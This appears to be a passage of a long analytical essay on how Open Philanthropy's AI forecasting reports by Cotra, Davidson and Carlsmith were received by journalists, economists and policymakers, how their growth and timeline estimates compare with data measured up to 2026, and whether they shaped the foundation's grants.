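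The result does not prove that the judges were biased, because Schukraft did not say how many of the 135 entries argued for more danger and how many for less. If half the strong entries had argued for more danger and the judges had ignored which side an entry took, the chance of all six winners being sceptical would have been under 2%. If four-fifths of the strong entries were sceptical, it would have been about 26%. People who already agreed with the foundation that AI was dangerous may have seen less reason to enter.

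Yudkowsky's claim about later events is stronger for timelines than for risk. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected in 2022, but the essay on markets made a claim about what investors believed, and that claim can be true even if the investors were wrong. People have changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but no event has yet shown who was right.

Yudkowsky extended the charge to professional forecasters, suggesting that they might have learned which kind of disagreement the foundation would welcome. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. Cotra had publicly forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost only $300 million even in 2050. Forecasters who wanted to please the foundation by agreeing with it would have given higher numbers.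 The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that most of the world, including the superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI. That is a good answer about the tournament, whose participants had finished before the foundation made its grants to the institute. It does not explain why Open Philanthropy's own employees, whose views varied widely, gave no prize to an essay arguing for an earlier date or a greater danger.

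## 2021 to 2026: how journalists, academics and policymakers received the reports

Most of the critics described so far came to the reports through the foundation's invitations, its contests or the forums. Journalists, university economists and government officials mostly did not, and they had to decide how seriously to take long documents published by a funder whose own grants depended on the questions discussed.

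### Journalists

Davidson's report on explosive growth gave reporters a striking number and a dispute to cover, since his guide to the text pointed readers to the reviews. A reporter used both in *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI from early 2024. The reporter described Open Philanthropy as a leading funder of effective altruist causes and took the opposing case from Benjamin Jones, whom the foundation had "recruited to review Davidson's paper" and whose objection to the report is the best known. The article quotes Jones's published review and Davidson's admission in their exchange that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth.

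The reporter also called Jones, who said that robots able to match people both physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". The reporter found that the two sides disagreed less than expected about what such machines would do to the economy. They disagreed more about when the machines would arrive and whether capable robots would soon follow capable software. Davidson's calculation started from AI that can do any remote job. His 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth took into account the step from remote to physical work, so the figure would be lower for someone who expects robots to lag far behind.

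Davidson had put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, but the reporter left out that probability and wrote that he "believes" AI will raise growth from 3% to 30%. The probability and the growth rate were both 30%, which probably added to the confusion. The reporter also wrote that Davidson saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The 2021 estimate had relied on a 45% chance by 2080, so the reporter combined an old growth scenario with a newer, much earlier date.

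The article relies on six people for its arguments about explosive growth, and five of them had some tie to the foundation. Davidson had written the report for it, and Jones and Anton Korinek had reviewed his work. Ege Erdil worked at Epoch, which the foundation funded, and Basil Halperin had shared one of the foundation's two largest contest prizes. The reporter mentioned Jones's tie and Epoch's funding but not Korinek's review or Halperin's prize. These people disagreed with one another, so the ties did not make the article one-sided. The ties do show how hard it was by 2024 to find someone who had studied the question closely and had no connection to the foundation.

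The sixth was the economist Samuel Hammond, who had been asked for his opinion of both Davidson's report and Epoch's later review of the arguments. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he called them useful as thought experiments but limited in method. He argued with both as research rather than dismissing them as a funder's opinion.

Other magazines passed on the ideas less directly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cited "one important work" for the claim that AI would go from performing 20% of human tasks to all of them in four years. This was almost certainly Davidson's January 2023 report, but readers have to find that out from a footnote.

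Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* presents Epoch's review as research, including the review's answer to the objection that physics limits growth. The Earth receives about 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, by the magazine's figures, and people use about 10¹³. If energy use kept pace with output, an economy growing at 30% a year would need all of that sunlight in about 26 years. Erdil told Understanding AI that people use 0.01% of the energy the Earth gets from the Sun, which would add only nine years. Energy limits would therefore allow a decade of explosive growth, but could well stop it from lasting a century.

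By 2026, reporters were also asking where the foundation's money came from. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, ran on a $36 million grant and was funded by Coefficient Giving. According to Stan, the next wave of such money, $40 billion a year, depended on two companies' stock market listings. If AI companies' share prices determine how much funders can give, the people who fund work on AI's dangers also have a stake in AI's commercial success. Open Philanthropy had not asked its reviewers to consider that conflict.

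### What economists took from the reports

Academic economists have made more visible use of the foundation's estimate for the brain than of its report on growth. Philip Trammell and Korinek had both reviewed drafts of Davidson's growth report, but they did not cite it in their survey of the economics of transformative AI, which they released in October 2023 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. They took their data on world output since 1500 from Roodman, and cited Carlsmith's brain report when they wrote that the largest AI models had become comparable in complexity to human brains.

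When Trammell and Korinek revised the survey in September 2025, they did cite Davidson's report, but in the conclusion and on a different subject. They noted that people on both sides of the existential risk debate treat AI's capacity for rapid growth as a rough measure of how much damage it could do, and cited Davidson for one of two contrasting views.

They did not necessarily think poorly of Davidson's work. In their survey, they collect formal models and decline to say how likely any outcome is, whereas Davidson's main contribution was to weigh such models and reach a probability. They also describe much the same mechanism as he does. In one of their models, if land and other fixed resources take 5% of income, automating all human work multiplies the growth rate by about 13. If the share is 10%, as in Davidson's simple model, the growth rate is multiplied by nearly seven.

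In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, a podcast interview with Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch's review, the host asked why academic economists took so little interest if explosive growth was so plausible. In 2023, Trammell and Korinek had blamed a widespread norm of studying only scenarios in which long-run growth stays roughly constant, as it has for the past century or two. If they are right, the forecasts of about 2% growth that Davidson treated as the best evidence against his view partly reflect this modelling habit, which makes them weaker evidence against explosive growth but doesn't provide evidence for it.

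Researchers in this literature rely more on Carlsmith's estimate than on anything in Davidson's report. Trammell and Korinek combined his figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second with the stock of Nvidia chips expected in early 2026. They concluded that, with software as efficient as the brain, the chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same estimate in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. At 2023 prices, the hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000. In their model, people reinvest output in more AI workers and machines, and technology does not improve. With AI workers at that price, the economy grows by 30% a year if people save about a fifth of output, an ordinary saving rate for Western countries.

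Both results change a great deal if Carlsmith's number is wrong. The table applies the two calculations to the full range from his first method, which counted signals between nerve cells.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Hardware for one AI worker | Share of output people must save for 30% growth | Virtual researchers the chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $150 | 0.8% | 1 billion |
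| 10¹⁴ | $1,500 | 4% | 100 million |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | $15,000 | 20% | 10 million |
| 10¹⁶ | $150,000 | 100% | 1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | $1.5 million | impossible | 100,000 |

If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate, people would have to save everything they produce. Falling hardware prices would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years at Cotra's assumed rate, with prices halving every two and a half years. But the economists gave Carlsmith's central estimate without the range, and it was the one major input for which the foundation had published notes of conversations but no reviews. They cited Davidson's report, which had eight published reviews, only in passing. Published reviews evidently had little effect on which of the foundation's numbers economists used.

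Davidson has had more success in the field since then. The 2025 survey draws on a paper he wrote with Daniel Eth about how quickly software becomes more efficient. It also cites his paper with Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek on whether automating AI research is enough for a growth explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) lists at least seven works that he wrote alone or with others. One of his co-authors on the growth explosion paper was a former reviewer, and another had won the foundation's contest. Being reviewed may have helped him more by introducing him to collaborators than by vouching for his work.

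### How the numbers changed in quotation

Epoch's review builds most directly on Davidson's work. Erdil and Besiroglu adopted his definition of explosive growth and extended his argument about increasing returns. Using his estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, they showed that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by only about 60%, so the argument need not assume that an economy can be copied. They arrived at a higher probability of explosive growth than Davidson had. They thanked Davidson and Korinek for feedback and Open Philanthropy for its support.

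Erdil and Besiroglu also misreported Davidson's estimate, writing that he gave explosive growth a 30% chance "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems". The 30% was his overall figure, which already allowed for the possibility that such AI might not arrive. His estimates imply a chance of about 60% if AI able to do any remote job arrives by 2080.

In 2023 Trammell and Korinek made a similar mistake about Epoch, citing Erdil and Besiroglu as giving a 50% chance of a tenfold rise in growth if artificial general intelligence arrives this century. Erdil and Besiroglu had given roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth would both happen. Unless they thought automation certain, their probability of explosive growth given widespread automation must be higher than 50%.

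Both mistakes make the people cited look more doubtful than they were about what advanced AI would do. Davidson had commented on the first work and Korinek had helped write the second, so the mistakes didn't come from a lack of informed readers. Catching them required comparing each sentence with its source, which a reader asked for general feedback has little reason to do. NBER circulates its working papers without peer review, so no referee had checked the survey either.

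### Why later growth forecasts differ so much

In March 2025 Epoch went beyond reviewing arguments and released its own model, described in *GATE* (2025). Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI perform a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch said that work by Hans Moravec and Cotra had inspired the model's link between computing power and the tasks AI can perform. Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited both researchers as examples of the same mistake. Like Cotra, Epoch let readers change the inputs, in its case through an online simulator.

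In June, two of the model's builders, Potlogea and Ho (2025), reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and would pass 30% once it had automated between 50% and 70%. They then assumed, as a sceptic might, that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, that developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never found other tasks. Even with these obstacles, growth reached 12% with 40% of tasks automated and became explosive at around full automation.

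This can be true even if Benjamin Jones is right that the tasks AI cannot do hold back everything else. Jones was mainly concerned with how much richer automation could make people, while Potlogea and Ho were describing how fast they would get there. Under the formula from Davidson's exchange with Jones, and at the elasticity Epoch assumed (about 0.6), unlimited output in 30% of tasks raises total output by roughly 73%, or to about two and a half times its original level if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At 20% growth, the economy would reach those levels in three to five years. It could keep growing at that speed only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

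Potlogea and Ho acknowledged flaws in the model. It predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they thought extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate project. They took this as a sign partly that the world invests too little and partly that the model leaves something out. The second explanation seems safer, since investors have their own money at stake and the model's builders could not identify the main cause of the gap. Potlogea and Ho still thought that anyone who gives explosive growth this century less than a 1% chance is overconfident. That would include Dietrich Vollrath, who had told the foundation in 2021 that the chance was about 0% for world output.

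They contrasted their results with the forecast of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. Trammell and Korinek list his paper among studies that focus more on how AI affects production than on how it affects research, where the strongest feedback loops operate. His forecast also covers only a decade, while Davidson's covers the rest of the century and depends on AI that can replace most workers, so both could be right.

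Chad Jones, who had commented on Davidson's report without publishing a review, has since studied bottlenecks with Christopher Tonetti. They measured how much automation contributed to American growth over the past 70 years and used the results to simulate the future. According to Coey's summary in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they found that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Benjamin Jones had told Davidson in 2021 that the argument needed better evidence about bottlenecks, and a study based on historical data is a more useful answer than more opinions would be. Chad Jones and Tonetti still assume, however, that past automation can predict how AI will spread through the economy.

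Other economists have challenged stronger claims than Davidson's. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), Moll and Imas argued that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. The forecasts they disputed included Dario Amodei's of 10–15% a year and a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Davidson's reviewers, that the coming decade could see 30% or more. They explicitly declined to argue about 2080 or 2100, the period in which most of Davidson's probability lay.

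| Source | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | About a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year | By 2100 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | About a 50% chance of widespread automation and then explosive growth | By 2100 |
| Acemoglu, 2025 | AI adds less than 2% to American output | Ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher | By 2040 |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Growth of 4–5% a year, with 10% extremely unlikely | Next 10 to 15 years |
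| Aschenbrenner, as Moll and Imas quote him | Growth could reach 30% a year or more | The decade ahead |

Davidson's and Epoch's forecasts run to 2100, so both are compatible with slow growth over the next decade. The shorter-term forecasts conflict with one another. Aschenbrenner's 30% is far above the other three, and growth of 4–5% a year would require AI to add much more than Acemoglu or Jones and Tonetti expect. Korinek has moved towards the faster forecasts. Cole (2026) reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek now leads research at Anthropic and warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

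The disagreement is partly about history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy granted that past accelerations give some reason to expect another, but pointed out that economists don't usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence. Michael Kremer's theory, which Davidson relied on, does attribute the very long-run acceleration to something similar, a growing number of people who could have ideas. Readers' views of AI will therefore depend partly on which account of history they already accept. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly concluded that technologists and economists had stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they began with different beliefs and not because they disagreed about AI.

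### Social scientists and the charge of insularity

Some scholars studied the community that produced and read such reports. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University did so in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which they wrote for a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a group decides what it knows. They traced the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and then examined four ways in which the community develops and spreads them:

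- career advice and web forums;
- AI forecasting;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

Cotra posted her draft report for the foundation on a forum, where it became the standard forecast and a reference for people planning careers. The foundation later ran a contest about the same questions. How a belief spreads does not determine whether it is true, but it does affect how much weight agreement deserves. If fifty people expect transformative AI around 2050 because they all read Cotra's report, a newcomer who hears this from each of them has still found only one forecast.

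Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe this community in detail and chose not to explore parallel ones in depth, so their account can't show that AI safety depends on forums, prizes or shared funders more than other young fields do. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the same special issue, also criticized the mainstream. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish.

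In late 2025, a Transformer reporter made the criticism of funders more concrete in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism paid for many of the field's training programmes and research groups. Many researchers and grantmakers lived and worked near one another, sometimes in the same buildings. The reporter thought that groupthink could be mistaken for truth in these conditions and that ideas were not getting enough scrutiny.

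The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Like Nate Soares's review, it shows that people who depend on the foundation's money can criticise its field in public. The reporter's complaint was less convenient for the foundation than Soares's.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual academic venues. They said everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Cotra's critics and now head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the practice because academic publishing is slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, he said, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". His argument is fair for quick experiments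 on new models, but it applies much less to the worldview reports, which were slow to write.

The shared-funder criticism also applies more to the years of the reports than to the present. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publication data, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union turned what had been a "one-donor field" into an international one. Venture capitalists invested about $268 million in safety companies. Researchers who disagree with Coefficient Giving now have far more places to apply than they did in 2020 and 2021, when the foundation was looking for reviewers.

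### Policymakers

Think tanks brought the argument about growth to readers in Washington. Besides Hammond, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute discussed it in June 2024 in *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*. He used Epoch's definition of explosive growth, itself modelled on Davidson's, and repeated the objection that growth models become unreliable so far outside historical experience. Epoch offered policymakers its simulator to explore how taxes, subsidies or labour laws might change the outcome.

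The reports also had a more direct route into government, through people who had been involved in them. Davidson worked as a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute after leaving the foundation, according to Lawfare. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation by late 2025, Transformer reported. In a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, Ahmed argued that members of the AI safety community had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensured them a continuing voice in debates about AI. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, went further and, citing work by Ahmed and her colleagues, said that the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

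These careers show that officials valued the authors' expertise, but not that they accepted the forecasts. A government can hire Davidson to study AI without believing that growth will reach 30%. An adviser's influence is also harder to check than a citation. Readers of an official document that cites a report can look up the reviews and see what Vollrath or Jones thought of it, but when an adviser draws on the report in a meeting, officials hear the objections only if the adviser raises them.

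## 2025 to 2026: the forecasts are checked against events

Nobody can check Cotra's forecast date for transformative AI until the technology arrives or clearly fails to. But she and Davidson had also forecast how fast companies would raise their spending on training, computing would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. By 2025 there were five years of measurements to compare with those forecasts.

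### What Davidson added to Cotra's model

Davidson's takeoff model, released in January 2023, measures AI by the effective compute used to train it and takes its training requirements mostly from Cotra's anchors. Cotra had assumed that chips and algorithms improve at rates that do not depend on what AI can do, but Davidson let AI change those rates. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe how automating more tasks attracts more investment and speeds up work on hardware. The model also lets AI speed up the search for better algorithms. All three lead to better AI, which can automate more tasks.

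Davidson's model includes a "wake-up", when investors realise what AI may be worth and spending starts to grow faster. This was still speculation when he released the report, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, but the boom in data centres soon showed he was right.

Davidson's central estimate was that training AI able to do every task would take about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2022, and that training AI able to do 20% of tasks would take a ten-thousandth of that. With effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, as in his original settings, crossing that gap would take ten years. The feedback loops shortened this to about three and a half years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the settings. Epoch had also written the code and run the simulations.

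### Five years of data

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's measurements. Scott Alexander drew on the results in February 2026 to explain why Cotra's date now looked about twenty years too late, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Alexander thought Cotra and Davidson had more or less predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing. They had ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's figure is about 200%, which means efficiency triples each year. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

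Alexander used Cotra's anchors to estimate that GPT-3 was roughly twelve orders of magnitude short of human-level AI. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The table shows how much of the difference comes from algorithms.

| Assumption about algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
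|---|---|---|
| 30% better each year (Cotra and Davidson) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Halving the computation needed every 16 months (Cotra's main source, unadjusted) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Halving it every 13 months (the fastest rate Cotra cited) | 5.3-fold | 17 |
| Three times better each year (Epoch) | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch's figures for everything | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. Most of the gap is because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, which would slow the growth of effective compute to about 2.5-fold a year. With five years at the faster rate and the rest at the slower one, the total is 28 years, which gives a date of 2048.

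The measured rate of algorithmic progress is an estimate, because nobody can observe that progress directly. Crox warned that better algorithms might not act as a simple multiplier on computation.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which had forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. Entering Epoch's numbers alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². This change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after considering slower and faster scenarios. Alexander reported the 2030 date but mentioned only the change to Epoch's numbers.

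He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and called this change the more debatable one. So the mistake about algorithms explains much, but not all, of the gap between Davidson's date and the dates common in 2026. In Crox's own fastest scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, but this had not happened by early December.

### Why the estimate was so low

Cotra had told readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that, of the four main parts of her model, she had thought about this one least.

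Her main source was the OpenAI study of image classifiers, which found a 16-month halving time, but she chose to assume a longer one. Researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like that study's, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

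These arguments were reasonable but supported the wrong conclusion. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 researchers had made most of the easy improvements on the study's image task, while the most advanced models could still improve a lot.

Cotra's adjustment to the published 16-month figure added less error to her forecast than the figure itself did. In the table, using the figure unadjusted shortens the wait from 22 years to 18, and switching to Epoch's rate shortens it by another five. Alexander made a similar point in her defence, writing that her date would still have been much too late even if she had rounded the published figure up instead of down.

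Her model also limited how far algorithms could improve, and those limits appear too strict, judging by the list a commenter copied into *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. For the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight, she allowed a total gain of 1,000 times the 2020 level by 2100. Algorithms that improve threefold each year would reach that limit in a little over six years. They would reach the short-horizon anchor's limit of 100 times in just over four. Readers who entered the faster rate without raising the limits would have seen the date move much less than it should.

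### Who noticed

The blogger nostalgebraist had quoted Cotra's admission and complained that "she spent time on the wrong things", but this was almost an aside to his argument about Moore's Law. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that her forecasts for algorithms, prices and spending were single guesses, even though she had called them much less stable than her estimates of the computation required.

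Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection in 2022, but even the faster rates he and Alexander tried, 55% to 70% a year, were about a third of what Epoch measured. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was at the low end of that range. David Roodman and Jennifer Lin, who wrote the best-known reviews, objected mainly to other points.

An invited reviewer of Davidson's report came closest. The reviewer filled in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* while the foundation was still deciding whether to publish, and objected to treating better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on computation. The reviewer compared two designs for language models. Transformers, the newer design, improve faster than the older one as developers add computation, so their advantage keeps growing. The reviewer calculated that an efficiency gain measured at 10²⁴ operations, about the scale of training at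 the time, would be about 150 times larger at 10³⁶. Three such changes of design would multiply the gain by several million. The reviewer also noted that this would make progress look faster on harder tasks, which is close to the explanation Alexander gave for the error in 2026.

At least in Davidson's report, the reviewer did catch the problem and rated it highly severe, but the interactive model still had effective compute growing only about 2.5-fold a year. The rest of the form helps explain why Davidson may not have acted on it. The reviewer called the report close to the best anyone could do with this kind of analysis, and rated two other problems as equally severe. One was that the gap between partial and full automation might be too small, and a larger gap would make takeoff slower. Davidson had to decide which objections mattered most, and they would not all have changed the forecast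 in the same direction.

His *Takeoff speeds report* thanks 27 people for feedback, including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Hobbhahn, all three of whom expected AI earlier than Cotra had. Trent Kannegieter, who published a critique of the report, argued for longer timelines because he thought AI was still one or two major breakthroughs away from abstract reasoning.

A reviewer in 2020 could hardly have supplied the right number, since the measurements that revealed it came later. But a careful reading of Cotra's own notes was enough to spot the weak point. The useful response would have been to replace her fixed rate with a wide range, which would have raised the model's probability of transformative AI before 2030 from about 8%.

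The reviewer of Davidson's report also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, or picking out surprising predictions that readers could check by about 2027. The reviewer wasn't enthusiastic about any of these ideas, but such tests are better suited to finding a wrong rate than asking more experts whether the rate looks reasonable.

Cotra had estimated how far engineers lag behind evolution partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In early 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, one of the 27 people Davidson had thanked, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they revealed very little about machine learning in 2020. Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* whether everyone had missed this.

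### Alexander's defence and the reply to it

Alexander thought that the model had otherwise held up remarkably well. Progress had come mostly from computation, as Cotra expected, and had been smooth enough to measure. Even her strangest anchors had little effect on the result, because the highest and lowest cancelled out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes it. He concluded that Cotra had understood the problem well but that one bad input had made her answer wrong.

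In a reply on LessWrong, one writer rejected this defence, arguing that rough estimates work when each guess is off by no more than a factor of two or so. If five such guesses are combined, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. But if someone doesn't understand the subject, a guess can be off by any amount, and averaging it with other guesses only hides this. The writer imagined an economist whose growth forecast gives some weight to the return of Christ and some to the arrival of helpful aliens, and said a prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the two cancel out.

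The analogy is unfair to some of the anchors but right about the cancelling. If the extreme anchors make no difference to the median, they can't count as extra evidence for it. Cotra's mistake also matters more than the writer claimed, because it was about a yearly rate and so compounds. Assuming 30% a year when the truth is 200% understates progress by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,300 after ten.

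The writer also disputed that training computation explained the speed of progress. From 2024, AI companies got large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Epoch's trend implies a 22-fold increase over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The writer saw longer reasoning as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considered it too small to count as one, and a commenter on the reply argued that letting models think for longer soon costs more than hiring people. GPT-5 is only one model, but it suggests that Cotra's framework omits something important.

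Another critic, commenting on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten, suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable date in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to reach it. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because there had been only one study of algorithmic progress to use. This is nearly right, though Cotra also knew of Katja Grace's 2013 survey and chose not to examine it in detail.

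The reader answered that Cotra gave about five reasons for moving her median to 2040 in 2022, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. She also said that the changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events. This shows that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020, but not that pressure kept her from choosing one. The reader conceded that the theory is worryingly hard to disprove.

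### Was the date wrong?

Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Many people who follow AI would agree, but forecasters still give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things.

In November 2026, Digg reported the view of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The Forecasting Research Institute published a panel's results in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates. Matthew Barnett and Holden Karnofsky gave their estimates in December 2025.

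| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it paid | 2052 |
| Barnett, December 2025 | The same | About 2045 |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Transformative AI | About 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
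| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | Before 2028 (65% likely) |
| Experts on the panel, 2026 | AI that beats top professionals (the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. Its members also answered in April and May, before the run of AI proofs that autumn. Still, its experts gave almost the same date in 2026 as Cotra had in 2020, and their milestone does not require any economic growth. Legg's milestone is much easier to reach than the panel's or Cotra's, so his date of 2027 and Cotra's date of 2052 could both be right.

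In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Barnett used Cotra's definition of transformative AI to defend her. He argued that events had not falsified her dates and that about 2050 was still reasonable for something so demanding. He has a point about the wording, because her definition depends on what growth would be if people used AI wherever it was profitable, and people may disagree about whether an AI qualifies even after it exists. But his defence doesn't show that her reasoning was sound. Cotra got her date by combining a requirement with a growth rate, and the growth rate was wrong. If transformative AI does arrive around 2050, she will have been right partly because another mistake offset that one.

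### Did the numbers control the money?

On 20 December 2025, two months before Alexander's essay, Yudkowsky asked anyone who knew the foundation's history to correct his account of it. He believed that Cotra's thirty-year forecast and Carlsmith's 5% estimate had controlled its funding, and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of better views. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative and that his institute should expect grant decisions to be based on roughly those views. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week while someone else calls people to the lifeboats.

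Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had earlier worked at a research centre funded by the foundation, agreed with part of this. He wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, they would be about thirty years and about 10%. But he thought these numbers had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders usually focus on cases where AI comes soon and is dangerous, where they can have the most effect. He also remembered a staff member refusing to tell him their view for fear that grantees would adopt it.

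Another person with knowledge of the foundation believed that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than thirty years and risks above 10%, and that most colleagues making these grants thought the risk was higher than Carlsmith did. This person cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that his figure of more than 10% by 2036 was important to how highly the foundation ranked AI. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years were left. He added that people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted less policy work and faster spending, and that he still thought both would have been mistakes.

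Karnofsky's 2016 statement is the best evidence because he wrote it years before anyone accused him of anything. It shows that a chance of early AI was already influencing grants four years before Cotra's report. The other evidence is recollection, mostly from people the foundation employed or funded. Nobody published a breakdown of grants by the timeline they assumed, which would have been much stronger evidence. Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky's side. According to one commenter, the foundation had written that it could have given his institute anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure partly for the signal it would send.

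Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that money given "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good, because researchers know what their funder believes. This differs from his original claim that dissenting views had no power over funding, which the replies give good reason to doubt. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether the grants produced useful work.

His point about publicity was better supported. Several replies show that people close to the foundation privately held much shorter timelines than those it published. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had asked eight people at the university's Future of Humanity Institute for their median dates. Their answers ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's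 report forecast. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people the foundation worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared drawing others into building AI without convincing them of the danger.

Ord's dates refute Yudkowsky's claim that effective altruists at Oxford all expected AI to be far off. But readers in 2020 could not see those dates. They saw a long report with a median of about 2050, which Karnofsky recommended a year later as expert-reviewed. This gave a misleading picture of what informed people thought, even if nobody suppressed the shorter estimates.

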